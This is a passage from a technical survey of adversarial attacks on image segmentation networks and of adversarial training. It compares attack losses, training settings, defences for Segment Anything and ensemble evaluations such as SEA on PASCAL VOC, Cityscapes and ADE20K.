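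The probabilities have to come from the softmax. Croce and colleagues instead describe CosPGD with a sigmoid, which is applied to each logit separately. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and a wrong class has 9, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.018, so the pixel's weight is about 0.02. The sigmoid gives both classes more than 0.99, so the weight is 0.70 and the pixel still counts heavily, although the network clearly misclassifies it. When Agnihotri and colleagues compared the two versions on an adversarially trained network at 12/255, the softmax version lowered mIoU to 12.7% and the sigmoid version only to 21.1%. This probably explains part of CosPGD's weak results in the comparison by Croce and colleagues.

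The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the need for a separate weight. It measures how far the prediction p is from the correct answer e, the same vector with a 1 for the correct class, by comparing both with their midpoint m = (p + e)/2:

D(p, e) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(e ‖ m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how one probability distribution differs from another. Unlike cross-entropy, D cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ · p_y · log(1 + 1/p_y), which goes to zero as p_y does. Misclassified pixels therefore have less influence on the gradient as the network becomes more confident in the wrong class.

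For two classes, the formulas give these gradient lengths. The CosPGD column treats the cosine as a fixed number within each step.

| Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

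All three alternatives reduce the influence of confidently wrong pixels, but none increases the influence of confidently right ones. A pixel classified correctly with probability 0.99 still hardly affects the next step, and the pixels near the decision boundary have the most influence.

*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) makes the position of the peak adjustable. Its loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p_y^(1−q), and a lower bound on the squared length of the result is greatest at p_y = (1 − q)/(2 − q). Setting q = −2 puts the peak at 0.75, among pixels that are still classified correctly, while q = 1 gives plain cross-entropy. The attack moves q from −2 to 1 as it runs. The comparison with the other losses used the same optimiser and 300 steps. The table shows the pixel accuracy left on a PASCAL VOC network that Croce and colleagues had trained adversarially at 4/255,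 so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

An attack using plain cross-entropy misses a lot at a perturbation limit of 12/255, but at 4/255, the limit used in training, the results of all six attacks are within half a point of one another.

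Whether the masked or the Jensen-Shannon attack is stronger also depends on the perturbation limit. Croce and colleagues conjecture that a large perturbation pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely revert, so a mask can safely ignore them. Under a small limit, more pixels stay near the boundary, and the loss has to balance all of them. Croce and colleagues include both losses, along with the balanced mask, in their evaluation ensemble, SEA.

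### Regions, features and spreading thresholds

RP-PGD, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, also takes into account what happened to each pixel earlier in the attack. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *RP-PGD*, divide the pixels into three regions:

- The true region contains pixels that the network has labelled correctly at every step so far.
- The boundary region contains pixels that started right and have been wrong at least once. They stay in this region even if they turn right again.
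- The false region contains pixels that the network got wrong on the clean image.

At step i of N, the cross-entropy has a weight of (2N − i)/2N in the true region, (i − 1)/2N in the boundary region and 1/2N in the false region. In a three-step attack, the true region's weight falls from 5/6 to 1/2, the boundary region's rises from 0 to 1/3, and the false region's stays at 1/6. The false region gets little weight because its pixels tend to stay misclassified; in a 100-step PGD attack on PSPNet, fewer than 1% of them ever became correct. But 1/2N is only small when N is large. By the two-class formula, in the first step of a three-step attack, a false-region pixel whose correct class has probability 0.01 still has twice the influence of a true-region pixel whose correct class has probability 0.9.

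The other part of RP-PGD attacks the network's internal features, the numbers it computes for each location before assigning classes. For each class, the attack averages the features of the true-region pixels to get a prototype. It then perturbs the image to raise the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prototypes, because the last layer can hardly separate classes whose features look the same. The full loss is 0.75 times the region loss plus 0.25 times the prototype loss.

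Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately with 100-step attacks on an adversarially trained PSPNet. Attacking only the true region left an mIoU of 13.4%. Adding the boundary region lowered it to 10.1%, adding the false region to 9.8%, and adding the prototypes to 7.7%. The prototype loss alone left an mIoU of 26.2%. So most of the gain from the regions came from keeping pixels misclassified once the attack had flipped them.

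EroSeg, which Song and colleagues published in January 2026, starts from the pixels that are easiest to flip. It attacks those that the network labels correctly with a confidence below a threshold τ, then raises the threshold at each step:

τₜ = 1 − (1 − τ₀) · e^(−βt)

With their settings, τ₀ = 0.8 and β = 0.8, the threshold is 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three. Foreground pixels have a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. The idea is that a segmentation network uses context to correct isolated errors, so the attack should first cause errors where the network is unsure and then spread them into stable areas.

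This design rests partly on an experiment in which Song and colleagues attacked only correct pixels with a confidence of 1. The attack had almost no effect, and they concluded that such pixels are stable. This is weak evidence, because the cross-entropy gradient is zero when p_y is 1, so the attack would have had no direction to follow even if those pixels were fragile. TsallisPGD works in roughly the opposite order, emphasising confident pixels first and weaker ones later. Matyasko and colleagues did not include EroSeg in their comparison, so it is unclear which order is better.

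### Whether a stronger attack trains a stronger network

Gu and colleagues proposed SegPGD for training as well as testing. They reasoned that if an attack finds more damaging images in the same number of steps, training on those images should make a network more robust without extra computation. They trained PSPNet with each attack and measured mIoU under 100 steps of PGD.

| Dataset and training steps | Trained on PGD | Trained on SegPGD |
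|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 steps | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, 7 steps | 17.0 | 19.2 |
| Cityscapes, 3 steps | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Cityscapes, 7 steps | 22.8 | 23.1 |

SegPGD leads in every comparison, but by a wide margin in only one. Agnihotri et al., Zhang et al. and Song et al. each make the same argument for their own attack and report that training on it gave the best results.

Croce and colleagues tried adversarial training with the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses, saw "no improvements over the cross-entropy loss", and went back to plain PGD. They argue that the same property makes the Jensen-Shannon divergence good for attacking and bad for training. Pixels that are already confidently wrong contribute little to its gradient, so an attacker can concentrate on the remaining pixels. But those wrong pixels need to produce a large gradient when the weights are updated in training, because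 they are the errors that most need correcting.

This explanation is convincing for the weight update, but the attack on the image can use a different loss. SegPGD training changes the loss only for the attack and keeps cross-entropy for the update, so the explanation does not apply to it. Croce and colleagues report their trials in one sentence, without figures, and do not say whether they changed the loss for the attack, the update or both, so their result does not directly contradict the others.

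There is another reason to doubt that a stronger attack must be better for training. Zhang and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues for this principle, but in that earlier work a stronger attack meant one that reached a higher value of the same loss that training then reduced. In segmentation, a stronger attack usually means one that makes more pixels wrong, and such an attack can produce a lower loss. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at each. One attack lowers that probability to 0.0001 at 10 pixels, and another lowers it to 0.4 at 60 pixels. With two classes, accuracy falls to 90% under the first attack and 40% under the second, so the second is far stronger by that measure. But the average cross-entropy is 1.02 under the first attack and 0.59 under the second. If the goal is to minimise the worst-case cross-entropy, the first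 attack is the better one to train on. A defender who cares about the number of wrong pixels might still prefer the second, but the min-max argument is no longer a reason to expect it to work.

The best available test comes from Song and colleagues, who retrained two networks on two datasets with every attack, using three and seven steps. Under 20-step PGD, the networks trained on SegPGD had a lower mIoU than those trained on plain PGD in seven of the eight comparisons. Training on CosPGD gave a higher mIoU than training on plain PGD in four of the eight. Training on RP-PGD or EroSeg did so in all eight, although RP-PGD's smallest lead was 0.01 points. SegPGD is clearly a stronger attack than PGD, but it was not reliably better for training.

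Song and colleagues had an interest in EroSeg doing well but none in SegPGD doing worse than plain PGD, so their finding about SegPGD is more credible than their finding about EroSeg. The results in the RP-PGD paper add less independent support than they seem to. Its figures for PSPNet trained on PGD and SegPGD match those of Gu and colleagues to the second decimal, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the networks.

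The experiments also differ in how much a better loss could help. Croce and colleagues trained at 4/255, where the choice of loss barely affected the final strength of a 300-step attack. The papers that report gains trained older networks at about 8/255. A better loss may matter more in that setting, particularly when the attack has only three steps. However, the main tests in those papers use PGD with plain cross-entropy, which was the weakest attack at 8/255 and 12/255 in the comparison by Matyasko and colleagues.

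The evidence suggests that some segmentation-specific attacks can improve training by a few points, but that an attack's strength does not predict whether it will. Taking more steps has been more dependable. Song and colleagues found that going from three to seven steps increased robustness for all five attacks, on both networks and both datasets.

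## Running adversarial training: batches, attack steps and starting weights

After choosing an attack, a defender must choose the main training settings, which are the share of clean images in each batch, the number of attack steps, the number of epochs (passes over the training set) and the network's starting weights. Papers that propose new attacks usually don't vary the starting weights, but in one experiment changing them raised the share of pixels labelled correctly under attack from 3% to 87%.

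The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Load the starting weights into the backbone. The decoder, which turns the backbone's features into a segmentation map, starts from random weights.
2. Draw a batch of images and leave a share c of them clean.
3. Attack the rest against the current weights, using k steps and the limit ε.
4. Average the cross-entropy over the clean and attacked images and update all the weights.
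5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network has gone through the training set E times.

Setting c = 0 gives the min-max objective. The first work on adversarial training for segmentation used c = ½, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with handwritten digits.

### Half-clean batches

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, found that training on attacked images made it harder for a network to learn the clean ones. They therefore filled half of each batch with clean images, a mix that had already worked for large classifiers, and called this standard adversarial training. Their attack started from the clean image and took three steps of 0.01, and it could change each colour value by at most 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 8/255. A colour value so attacked reaches that limit only if its slope has the same sign at all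 three steps.

Their second method, DDC-AT, treats pixels differently according to whether the attack changes their label. It adds two temporary branches to the network, and all three branches share a backbone:

- The main branch labels every pixel of the attacked images, along with the clean pixels whose label survives the attack.
- The auxiliary branch labels the clean pixels whose label the attack changes.
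- The mask branch predicts which of the other two should handle each pixel.

If the network labels a kerb pixel as pavement in the clean image but as road in the attacked copy, the clean pixel goes to the auxiliary branch and the attacked one to the main branch. Once the network labels both as pavement, the clean pixel moves to the main branch. The training program finds these pixels by comparing the two predicted maps, and uses the result as the correct answer for the mask branch. Xu and colleagues report that the share of clean pixels in the auxiliary branch shrank towards zero during training. They then discarded the auxiliary and mask branches, so the finished network needed no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

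Under a six-step attack equivalent to PGD, a normally trained PSPNet had an mIoU of 5.4% on PASCAL VOC. Standard adversarial training raised this to 27.9% and DDC-AT to 33.8%. Clean mIoU fell from 76.9% to 74.3% with standard adversarial training and to 76.0% with DDC-AT. Both methods' scores are averages over two training runs, with standard deviations under attack of 3.2 points for standard adversarial training and 4.0 for DDC-AT, so the gap between them is somewhat uncertain. On Cityscapes the gap was smaller (25.8% against 28.7%), but scores varied much less between runs.

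SegPGD-AT, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2022, drops DDC-AT's branches. It splits each batch in half, attacks one half with SegPGD for three or seven steps, and adds the losses from the two halves. Gu and colleagues also ran much longer attacks on the published DDC-AT networks. The table gives their mIoU scores for PSPNet.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, 10 PGD steps | VOC, 100 steps | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, 10 steps | Cityscapes, 100 steps |
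|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| DDC-AT | 75.9 | 28.5 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 74.5 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 71.3 | 28.8 | 4.0 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.4 | 26.6 | 14.5 | 71.0 | 33.5 | 13.0 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.5 | 25.7 | 19.2 | 70.2 | 27.1 | 23.1 |

Xu and colleagues reported that going from six attack steps to 10 or 20 changed mIoU by no more than 2.5 points. In the later tests on PASCAL VOC, DDC-AT lost 9 points between 10 and 20 steps and about another 9 between 20 and 100. It scored higher there than three-step PGD training against 10-step attacks but lower against 100-step attacks.

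All these scores are now mainly of historical interest, because stronger attacks later reduced half-clean networks to almost nothing.

### Fully adversarial batches

Half-clean batches might give weak protection because an improvement on clean images can outweigh a decline on attacked ones. Suppose an update to the weights lowers the loss on clean images by 0.3 and raises it on attacked images by 0.2. The average loss falls by 0.05 with half-clean batches, but rises by 0.2 with fully adversarial ones.

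In principle, training doesn't need the clean images. Leaving an image unchanged (δ = 0) is one of the perturbations in the set, so the clean loss can never exceed the true worst-case loss, and a network with a small worst-case loss must also do well on clean images. This guarantee is of little use when training can't make the worst-case loss small.

Halmosi and colleagues compared the half-clean networks that Xu and colleagues had trained on three-step PGD with networks they trained themselves using the same settings, except that every image was attacked. Attacking every training image lowered PSPNet's clean mIoU from 66.7% to 24.3% on PASCAL VOC and from 61.9% to 32.7% on Cityscapes. Its clean pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC was still 79.3%, but most of those pixels are background. It labelled only 40.6% of object pixels correctly, compared with 86.7% for the half-clean network. The benefit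 was that the fully adversarial networks kept some pixel accuracy under strong attacks.

The batch mix alone does not explain this collapse, because Croce and colleagues also trained a PSPNet on only attacked images, and its clean mIoU was 68.9%. They used a limit of 4/255 where Halmosi and colleagues had used about 8/255, took five attack steps instead of three, adjusted the learning rate, and started from a robust backbone. The two groups score mIoU somewhat differently (67.5% and 75.9% for DDC-AT on PASCAL VOC), but that difference is far too small to explain a gap of 45 points. It is harder to tell which of the other changes mattered most, since no experiment varied them one at a time on this network.

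Song and colleagues (2026) still train on both clean and attacked images. Their objective adds the two losses, with a factor λ to balance them.

### What the attack steps cost

With k attack steps, an attacked image costs about k + 1 times as much as a clean one. If a share c of the batch stays clean, and the program attacks only the others, the average factor is

1 + (1 − c) · k

Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes 8 times as much compute as normal training if every image in the batch is attacked, and 4.5 times as much if half the images are left clean. Multiplying this factor by the number of epochs gives the compute for a whole run, in epochs of normal training. For example, 50 epochs with five attack steps on every image take as much compute as 300 normal epochs.

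Training attacks are short because each step adds computation. Gu and colleagues note that fooling a segmentation network can take more than 100 steps, which would make training take over 100 times as much computation. A single-step attack would only double the computation. Researchers have found ways to make single-step training work for classifiers, but Gu and colleagues argue that it does not work well for segmentation, because one step misleads too few pixels to give the network useful examples.

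### Starting from a robust backbone

A segmentation network's backbone usually comes from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without adversarial training. Croce and colleagues instead used a classifier that had already been adversarially trained at 4/255. They call the method PIR-AT, for pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, including the decoder's random starting weights.

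The robust version of the ConvNeXt-T backbone, a modern convolutional network, classifies 72.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the normal version. Under attack at 4/255, the robust version's accuracy is 49.5% and the normal version's is zero.

The next table shows their results on ADE20K, a harder dataset of everyday scenes with 151 classes, including background. They combined each backbone with a decoder called UPerNet and varied the number of steps and epochs. They trained every network at 4/255, attacking all the training images, and tested it at 4/255 with their SEA ensemble. Each cell in the last two columns gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU. The cost column comes from the formula above.

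| Dataset | Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost in normal epochs | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Clean | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | Clean | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | Clean | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 |
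| PASCAL VOC | Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | Clean | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 |
| ADE20K | Clean | 2 | 128 | 384 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| ADE20K | Robust | 2 | 128 | 384 | 72.0 / 34.7 | 45.9 / 15.1 |
| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 32 | 192 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 |
| ADE20K | Clean | 5 | 128 | 768 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 |
| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 128 | 768 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 |

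On PASCAL VOC, 50 epochs of adversarial training with two attack steps achieved almost nothing from a clean backbone but kept 86.7% of pixels correct from a robust one. A clean backbone needed either 300 epochs or five attack steps to reach about the same accuracy. With five steps, 50 epochs from a robust backbone also matched 300 from a clean one.

Adversarial training was harder on ADE20K. Two-step training from a clean backbone failed even after 128 epochs, and the resulting network had only 0.8% accuracy at 1/255, a quarter of the limit used in training. Starting from a robust backbone only partly fixed two-step training, and using five steps added another ten points of accuracy. Training for 32 epochs from a robust start gave better results under attack than 128 epochs from a clean one. Extending the robust-start run to 128 epochs barely changed accuracy under attack but raised mIoU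 from 13.7% to 17.2%, so the extra training apparently helped mostly with the less common classes.

It is unclear why two-step training fails from a clean backbone when, as Croce and colleagues point out, 50 epochs of it are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. PASCAL VOC's small size may be one reason. With 8,498 training images in batches of 128, 50 epochs give only about 3,300 weight updates, and 300 epochs about 20,000. ADE20K counts against this explanation, because two-step training failed there even with roughly 20,000 updates, from 128 epochs on about 20,000 images. The experiment can't show whether a harder dataset needs still more updates or two steps are too weak to teach a network much that it doesn't already know.

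The savings in computation also exclude the training that made the backbone robust. For one of their larger networks, the backbone came from a classifier that had been through 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images. By the same formula, that is about 75 times as many image passes as 50 epochs of five-step training on PASCAL VOC, although the ImageNet images are smaller. This hardly matters to most defenders, because they can download robust ImageNet classifiers for free. But whoever trained those classifiers also chose the perturbation set, so the extra computation would matter to someone who needed robustness to a different kind of change, or a backbone that nobody had yet trained this way.

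The method also works for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Croce and colleagues trained Segmenter, a transformer with fewer than half the parameters of their UPerNet, on ADE20K. With five attack steps and 128 epochs, the robust start raised Segmenter's accuracy under attack from 49.0% to 55.3%, almost the same as UPerNet's.

These networks date from 2023 and 2024 but are still the usual reference. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues used the UPerNet and Segmenter networks as the strongest robust models for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, and fell back on DDC-AT for Cityscapes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) collected public results for robust segmentation networks, including the UPerNet one, and concluded that segmentation methods still needed to improve significantly before they could be called reliable under attack.

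### When clean accuracy falls

Classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy when they are made robust. Halmosi and colleagues became suspicious of robust segmentation networks because they seemed to lose so little, and the suspicion was justified for half-clean training. High clean accuracy was also a warning sign among the two-step networks in the last table, where the networks with the best clean scores on each dataset had no robustness.

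However, a network can be robust and still lose little clean accuracy. The five-step UPerNet with a robust start had a clean accuracy of 92.7% on PASCAL VOC, against 93.4% after normal training, and it remained fairly robust to attacks at 4/255. The loss was larger on ADE20K, where its clean mIoU was 31.7%, almost five points below that of the non-robust two-step network.

Some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training seems to sacrifice is lost because the model hasn't trained for long enough. On PASCAL VOC, a model starting from a clean backbone and trained with five attack steps reached a clean mIoU of 73.1% after 50 epochs and 75.5% after 300, and its accuracy under attack improved as well. Starting from a robust backbone gave most of that improvement without the extra epochs. On ADE20K, the robust backbone raised clean mIoU from 26.1% to 31.7% for the same amount of training, even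 though the robust classifier was less accurate on clean images than the clean one.

Training with more attack steps tends to reduce clean accuracy further. When Song and colleagues raised the number of steps from three to seven, clean mIoU fell in 19 of their 20 comparisons. For PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, it fell from 65.6% to 56.2% with plain PGD and from 69.5% to 63.3% with EroSeg. Normal training gave 72.8%. Gu and colleagues saw almost no such drop for PSPNet on the same dataset. Both groups used a perturbation limit of 8/255 and included clean images in the training loss, so the size of the drop evidently depends on training details that neither paper isolates.

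### Promptable and frozen models

Everything so far assumes that the defender can retrain the whole network. That is harder with large general-purpose models such as Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. The user gives SAM a prompt, such as a point on an object or a box around it, and SAM returns a mask of that object without naming its class.

An attack on SAM therefore has no labels to change and can only spoil the shape of the mask. It also has to work for both kinds of prompt, because a perturbation that ruins the mask for a point prompt often leaves the mask for a box prompt intact. Long, Xu and colleagues designed their training attack in *Robust SAM* (2025) to address this problem.

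1. They switched off each output channel of SAM's image encoder in turn and measured how much the mask changed, once with a point prompt and once with a box.
2. They kept the channels that were among the five most important for both prompts.
3. They perturbed the image, in 20 steps with a limit of 16/255, to push those channels towards the negative of their usual values.

An attack counted as successful if the new mask overlapped the original by less than half for both prompts. On PASCAL VOC, the attack succeeded for 62.9% of images, compared with 44.4% for an attack designed for box prompts and 8.3% for one designed for point prompts.

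For the defence, Long and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining all of SAM's 94 million parameters, which is expensive and can make a model forget what it knew. They changed only the convolutional layers at the end of the encoder, and only in a very restricted way. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix of weights W into three parts:

W = U P Vᵀ

U and V contain the patterns that the layer responds to and produces, and the diagonal matrix P sets how strongly each pattern counts. Training adjusted only the numbers in P, 512 in all. The table compares the result with SAM-LoRA, which trains 144,000 added parameters. The scores are the average overlap between the predicted and correct masks of a single object, so they aren't comparable with the class-averaged mIoU elsewhere. SA-1B is the dataset Meta trained SAM on, and COCO is another collection of everyday photographs.

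| Test | Original SAM | SAM-LoRA | Robust SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, attacked | 6.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| COCO, attacked | 5.9 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| SA-1B, attacked | 8.1 | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, clean, box prompt | 87.1 | 63.4 | 80.9 |
| COCO, clean, box prompt | 78.8 | 49.4 | 64.2 |
| SA-1B, clean, box prompt | 94.0 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, clean, point prompt | 53.5 | 66.5 | 71.3 |

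Adjusting 512 numbers improved robustness more than adjusting 144,000, and it harmed clean performance less. The adaptation used only PASCAL VOC images, so the gains on COCO and SA-1B are encouraging. But clean overlap still fell by 20 points with box prompts on SA-1B. The improvement with point prompts on PASCAL VOC probably has little to do with robustness. A point on a wheel could mean the wheel or the car, and training on PASCAL VOC masks would teach the model to choose the whole object.

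The scores under attack are open to a more serious doubt. Long and colleagues describe the attacked images as a fixed dataset, with one part for adapting SAM and another for testing it. They do not mention recomputing the perturbations as the weights changed, which is essential in ordinary adversarial training. If they did not recompute them for the test either, the scores measure how well Robust SAM resists perturbations computed on the original SAM, which is a transfer attack and a much easier test.

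Transfer attacks are still a realistic threat to models of this kind because the original model is public. In *ForensicsSAM*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied tools for finding forged regions in images, built by fine-tuning models such as SAM. They showed that an attacker can compute effective perturbations using only the public model, without access to the fine-tuned model or its training data.

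*ASAM* (Li, Xiao and Tang, 2024) uses a similarly named method, adversarial tuning, to improve SAM's ordinary segmentation rather than its resistance to attacks.

Some developers freeze a large backbone and train only a small head on top of it for each task. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, call adversarial training "fundamentally incompatible" with this arrangement, and too expensive for large-scale pre-training. The frozen backbone is also a weakness shared by every head that uses it. Belousov and colleagues attacked DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, at 3/255 and cut its mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 79.3% to 10.5%. Their classification, depth estimation and image retrieval heads, which used the same backbone, also failed badly under attack.

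"Incompatible" is right for a developer who has to use the backbone as supplied, but it is too strong as a general claim. Whoever trains the backbone can make it robust before anyone freezes it, as the robust ImageNet classifiers show. That moves the work to the supplier, who would also have to choose a single perturbation set to cover every task that might later use the model.

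## Checking robustness with stronger attacks under the same limit

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a network is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. The network's score under attack is therefore only an upper bound on its score under the worst allowed perturbation. Stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered this bound for DDC-AT, the half-clean method from 2020. At a limit of about 8/255, its mIoU for PSPNet on PASCAL VOC was 33.8% in the original six-step test and 10.5% in Gu and colleagues' 100-step test. It fell to 1.3% when Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD for 300 steps, and to zero under a combination of three newer attacks.

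Extra steps are only part of the explanation. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) tested PSPNet networks on Cityscapes with five attacks, at a limit of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. The table gives mIoU for three of the attacks and for the worst of all five.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Worst of five |
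|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD, half-clean | 69.0 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| PGD, fully adversarial | 42.5 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 10.1 |

Halmosi and Jelasity also tested the networks with their own attack, CIRA+. Half of its objective is the usual cross-entropy, and the other half is the cosine similarity between the backbone's features and a random vector, which pulls the features away from their normal values. Under 120 steps of PGD, the half-clean networks still look better than the fully adversarial one. Under CIRA+ they have almost no robustness left, while the fully adversarial network does slightly better than it did under PGD. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have ranked these networks in the wrong order, even with 20 times as many steps. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesize that half-clean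 training disrupts the gradients that PGD follows without removing the damaging perturbations.

### Several losses and a shrinking limit

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) is the combination that brought DDC-AT to zero. It uses three of the losses that Croce and colleagues designed for segmentation: the Jensen-Shannon divergence, masked cross-entropy and its class-balanced variant. The full procedure for a limit ε is as follows.

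1. Choose one of the losses and start from a random perturbation of the image.
2. Take 90 steps with the limit relaxed to 2ε.
3. Clip the result to 1.5ε and take another 90 steps.
4. Clip it to ε and take the last 120 steps.
5. Repeat with the other two losses, so that every image has three attacked versions.
6. For pixel accuracy, keep the version of each image with the fewest correct pixels, and average over the images.
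7. For mIoU, search for the combination of versions that gives the lowest score over the whole test set.

The relaxed limit in steps 2 and 3 addresses a problem that Croce and colleagues noticed in early experiments. Their attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended limit, whichever loss they used, even though larger limits brought accuracy to zero. The gradients were evidently still informative, so the researchers let the attack find a damaging perturbation within a larger limit and then shrank it. For a final limit of 8/255, the attack starts within 16/255, then moves to 12/255 and then 8/255. They compared this schedule with 300 steps at the final limit, and with three runs of 100 steps from different random starts. The shrinking limit gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case, with the largest gains at a final limit of 12/255.

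SEA takes its steps with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size according to how the loss is progressing. A masked loss is an unreliable measure of progress, because it can drop when the attack succeeds and a pixel leaves the mask. SEA therefore applies the mask only when computing the gradient and judges progress by the unmasked loss.

The number of steps an attack needs has to be found by experiment. For a robust UPerNet on PASCAL VOC, accuracy under SEA fell substantially as the number of steps per loss rose from 50 to 300, but only by about another 0.1 points at 500. Repeating the evaluation with three random seeds gave an accuracy of 71.7% at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attack takes considerable computation, since three runs of 300 steps require 900 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1.3 million for the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC.

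Combining the losses makes the evaluation stronger because different images are vulnerable to different attacks. At 12/255, attacks using each of the three losses separately reduced that UPerNet's accuracy to 31.5%, 36.9% and 38.6%. Keeping the most damaging version of each image reduced it to 28.1%.

### Why mIoU needs a search

Choosing the worst version of each image separately works for pixel accuracy, because the test set's score is an average over images. But pooled mIoU adds up pixel counts across images before dividing, so the worst version of one image depends on the versions chosen for all the others.

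The earlier ten-by-ten image has 96 pixels of road and 4 of a pedestrian. In the second image, the network correctly finds a pedestrian of 40 pixels. One attack on the first image makes the network miss the small pedestrian entirely. Another leaves the pedestrian's labels correct but makes the network label 15 road pixels as pedestrian.

| Attack on the first image | mIoU of that image | Pooled mIoU of both images |
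|---|---|---|
| Erases the 4-pixel pedestrian | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Adds 15 false pedestrian pixels | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The first attack is stronger when each is judged on its own image, but the second lowers the pooled score far more. Choosing one of three versions for each of 1,449 images gives a 692-digit number of possible combinations, too many to try them all.

Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts with the single attack that gives the lowest pooled mIoU and uses that attack's version of every image. It then goes through the images in random order, tries the other attacks' versions of each one, and switches whenever that lowers the pooled mIoU. After 5 to 10 rounds, usually no single switch lowers it further. The search takes little computing time because it needs only the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each image and attack. It may still miss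 a combination with a lower mIoU, so even for a fixed set of attacks its result is an upper bound on the worst-case mIoU.

### What SEA did to published networks

The next table gives the pixel accuracy remaining after two earlier attacks, an attack using the best of the three new losses, and SEA. Each single attack ran for 300 steps. The CosPGD results use the sigmoid version, which is weaker than the one its designers recommend.

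| Network | Limit | CosPGD | SegPGD | Best single loss | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC, normal training | 1/255 | 17.2 | 12.9 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| PSPNet, VOC, DDC-AT | 2/255 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K, 2 steps, clean start | 1/255 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| UPerNet, VOC, 5 steps, robust start | 8/255 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 71.7 |
| UPerNet, VOC, 5 steps, robust start | 12/255 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 31.5 | 28.1 |
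| Segmenter, ADE20K, 5 steps, robust start | 8/255 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 34.2 | 33.3 |

DDC-AT is the clearest failure. It was trained at about 8/255, yet under SEA it labels only 0.2% of pixels correctly at 2/255. SegPGD had already reduced it to 3.9% at that limit, so SEA changes the conclusion little for this network. The difference between the attacks matters more for networks that have some robustness. At 12/255, the robust UPerNet has 45% accuracy under SegPGD, but its true robust accuracy is at most 28%.

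### The ten-attack evaluation

Halmosi and colleagues went further in 2024, running ten attacks from three sources on each of 22 adversarially trained networks and, for comparison, on normal networks.

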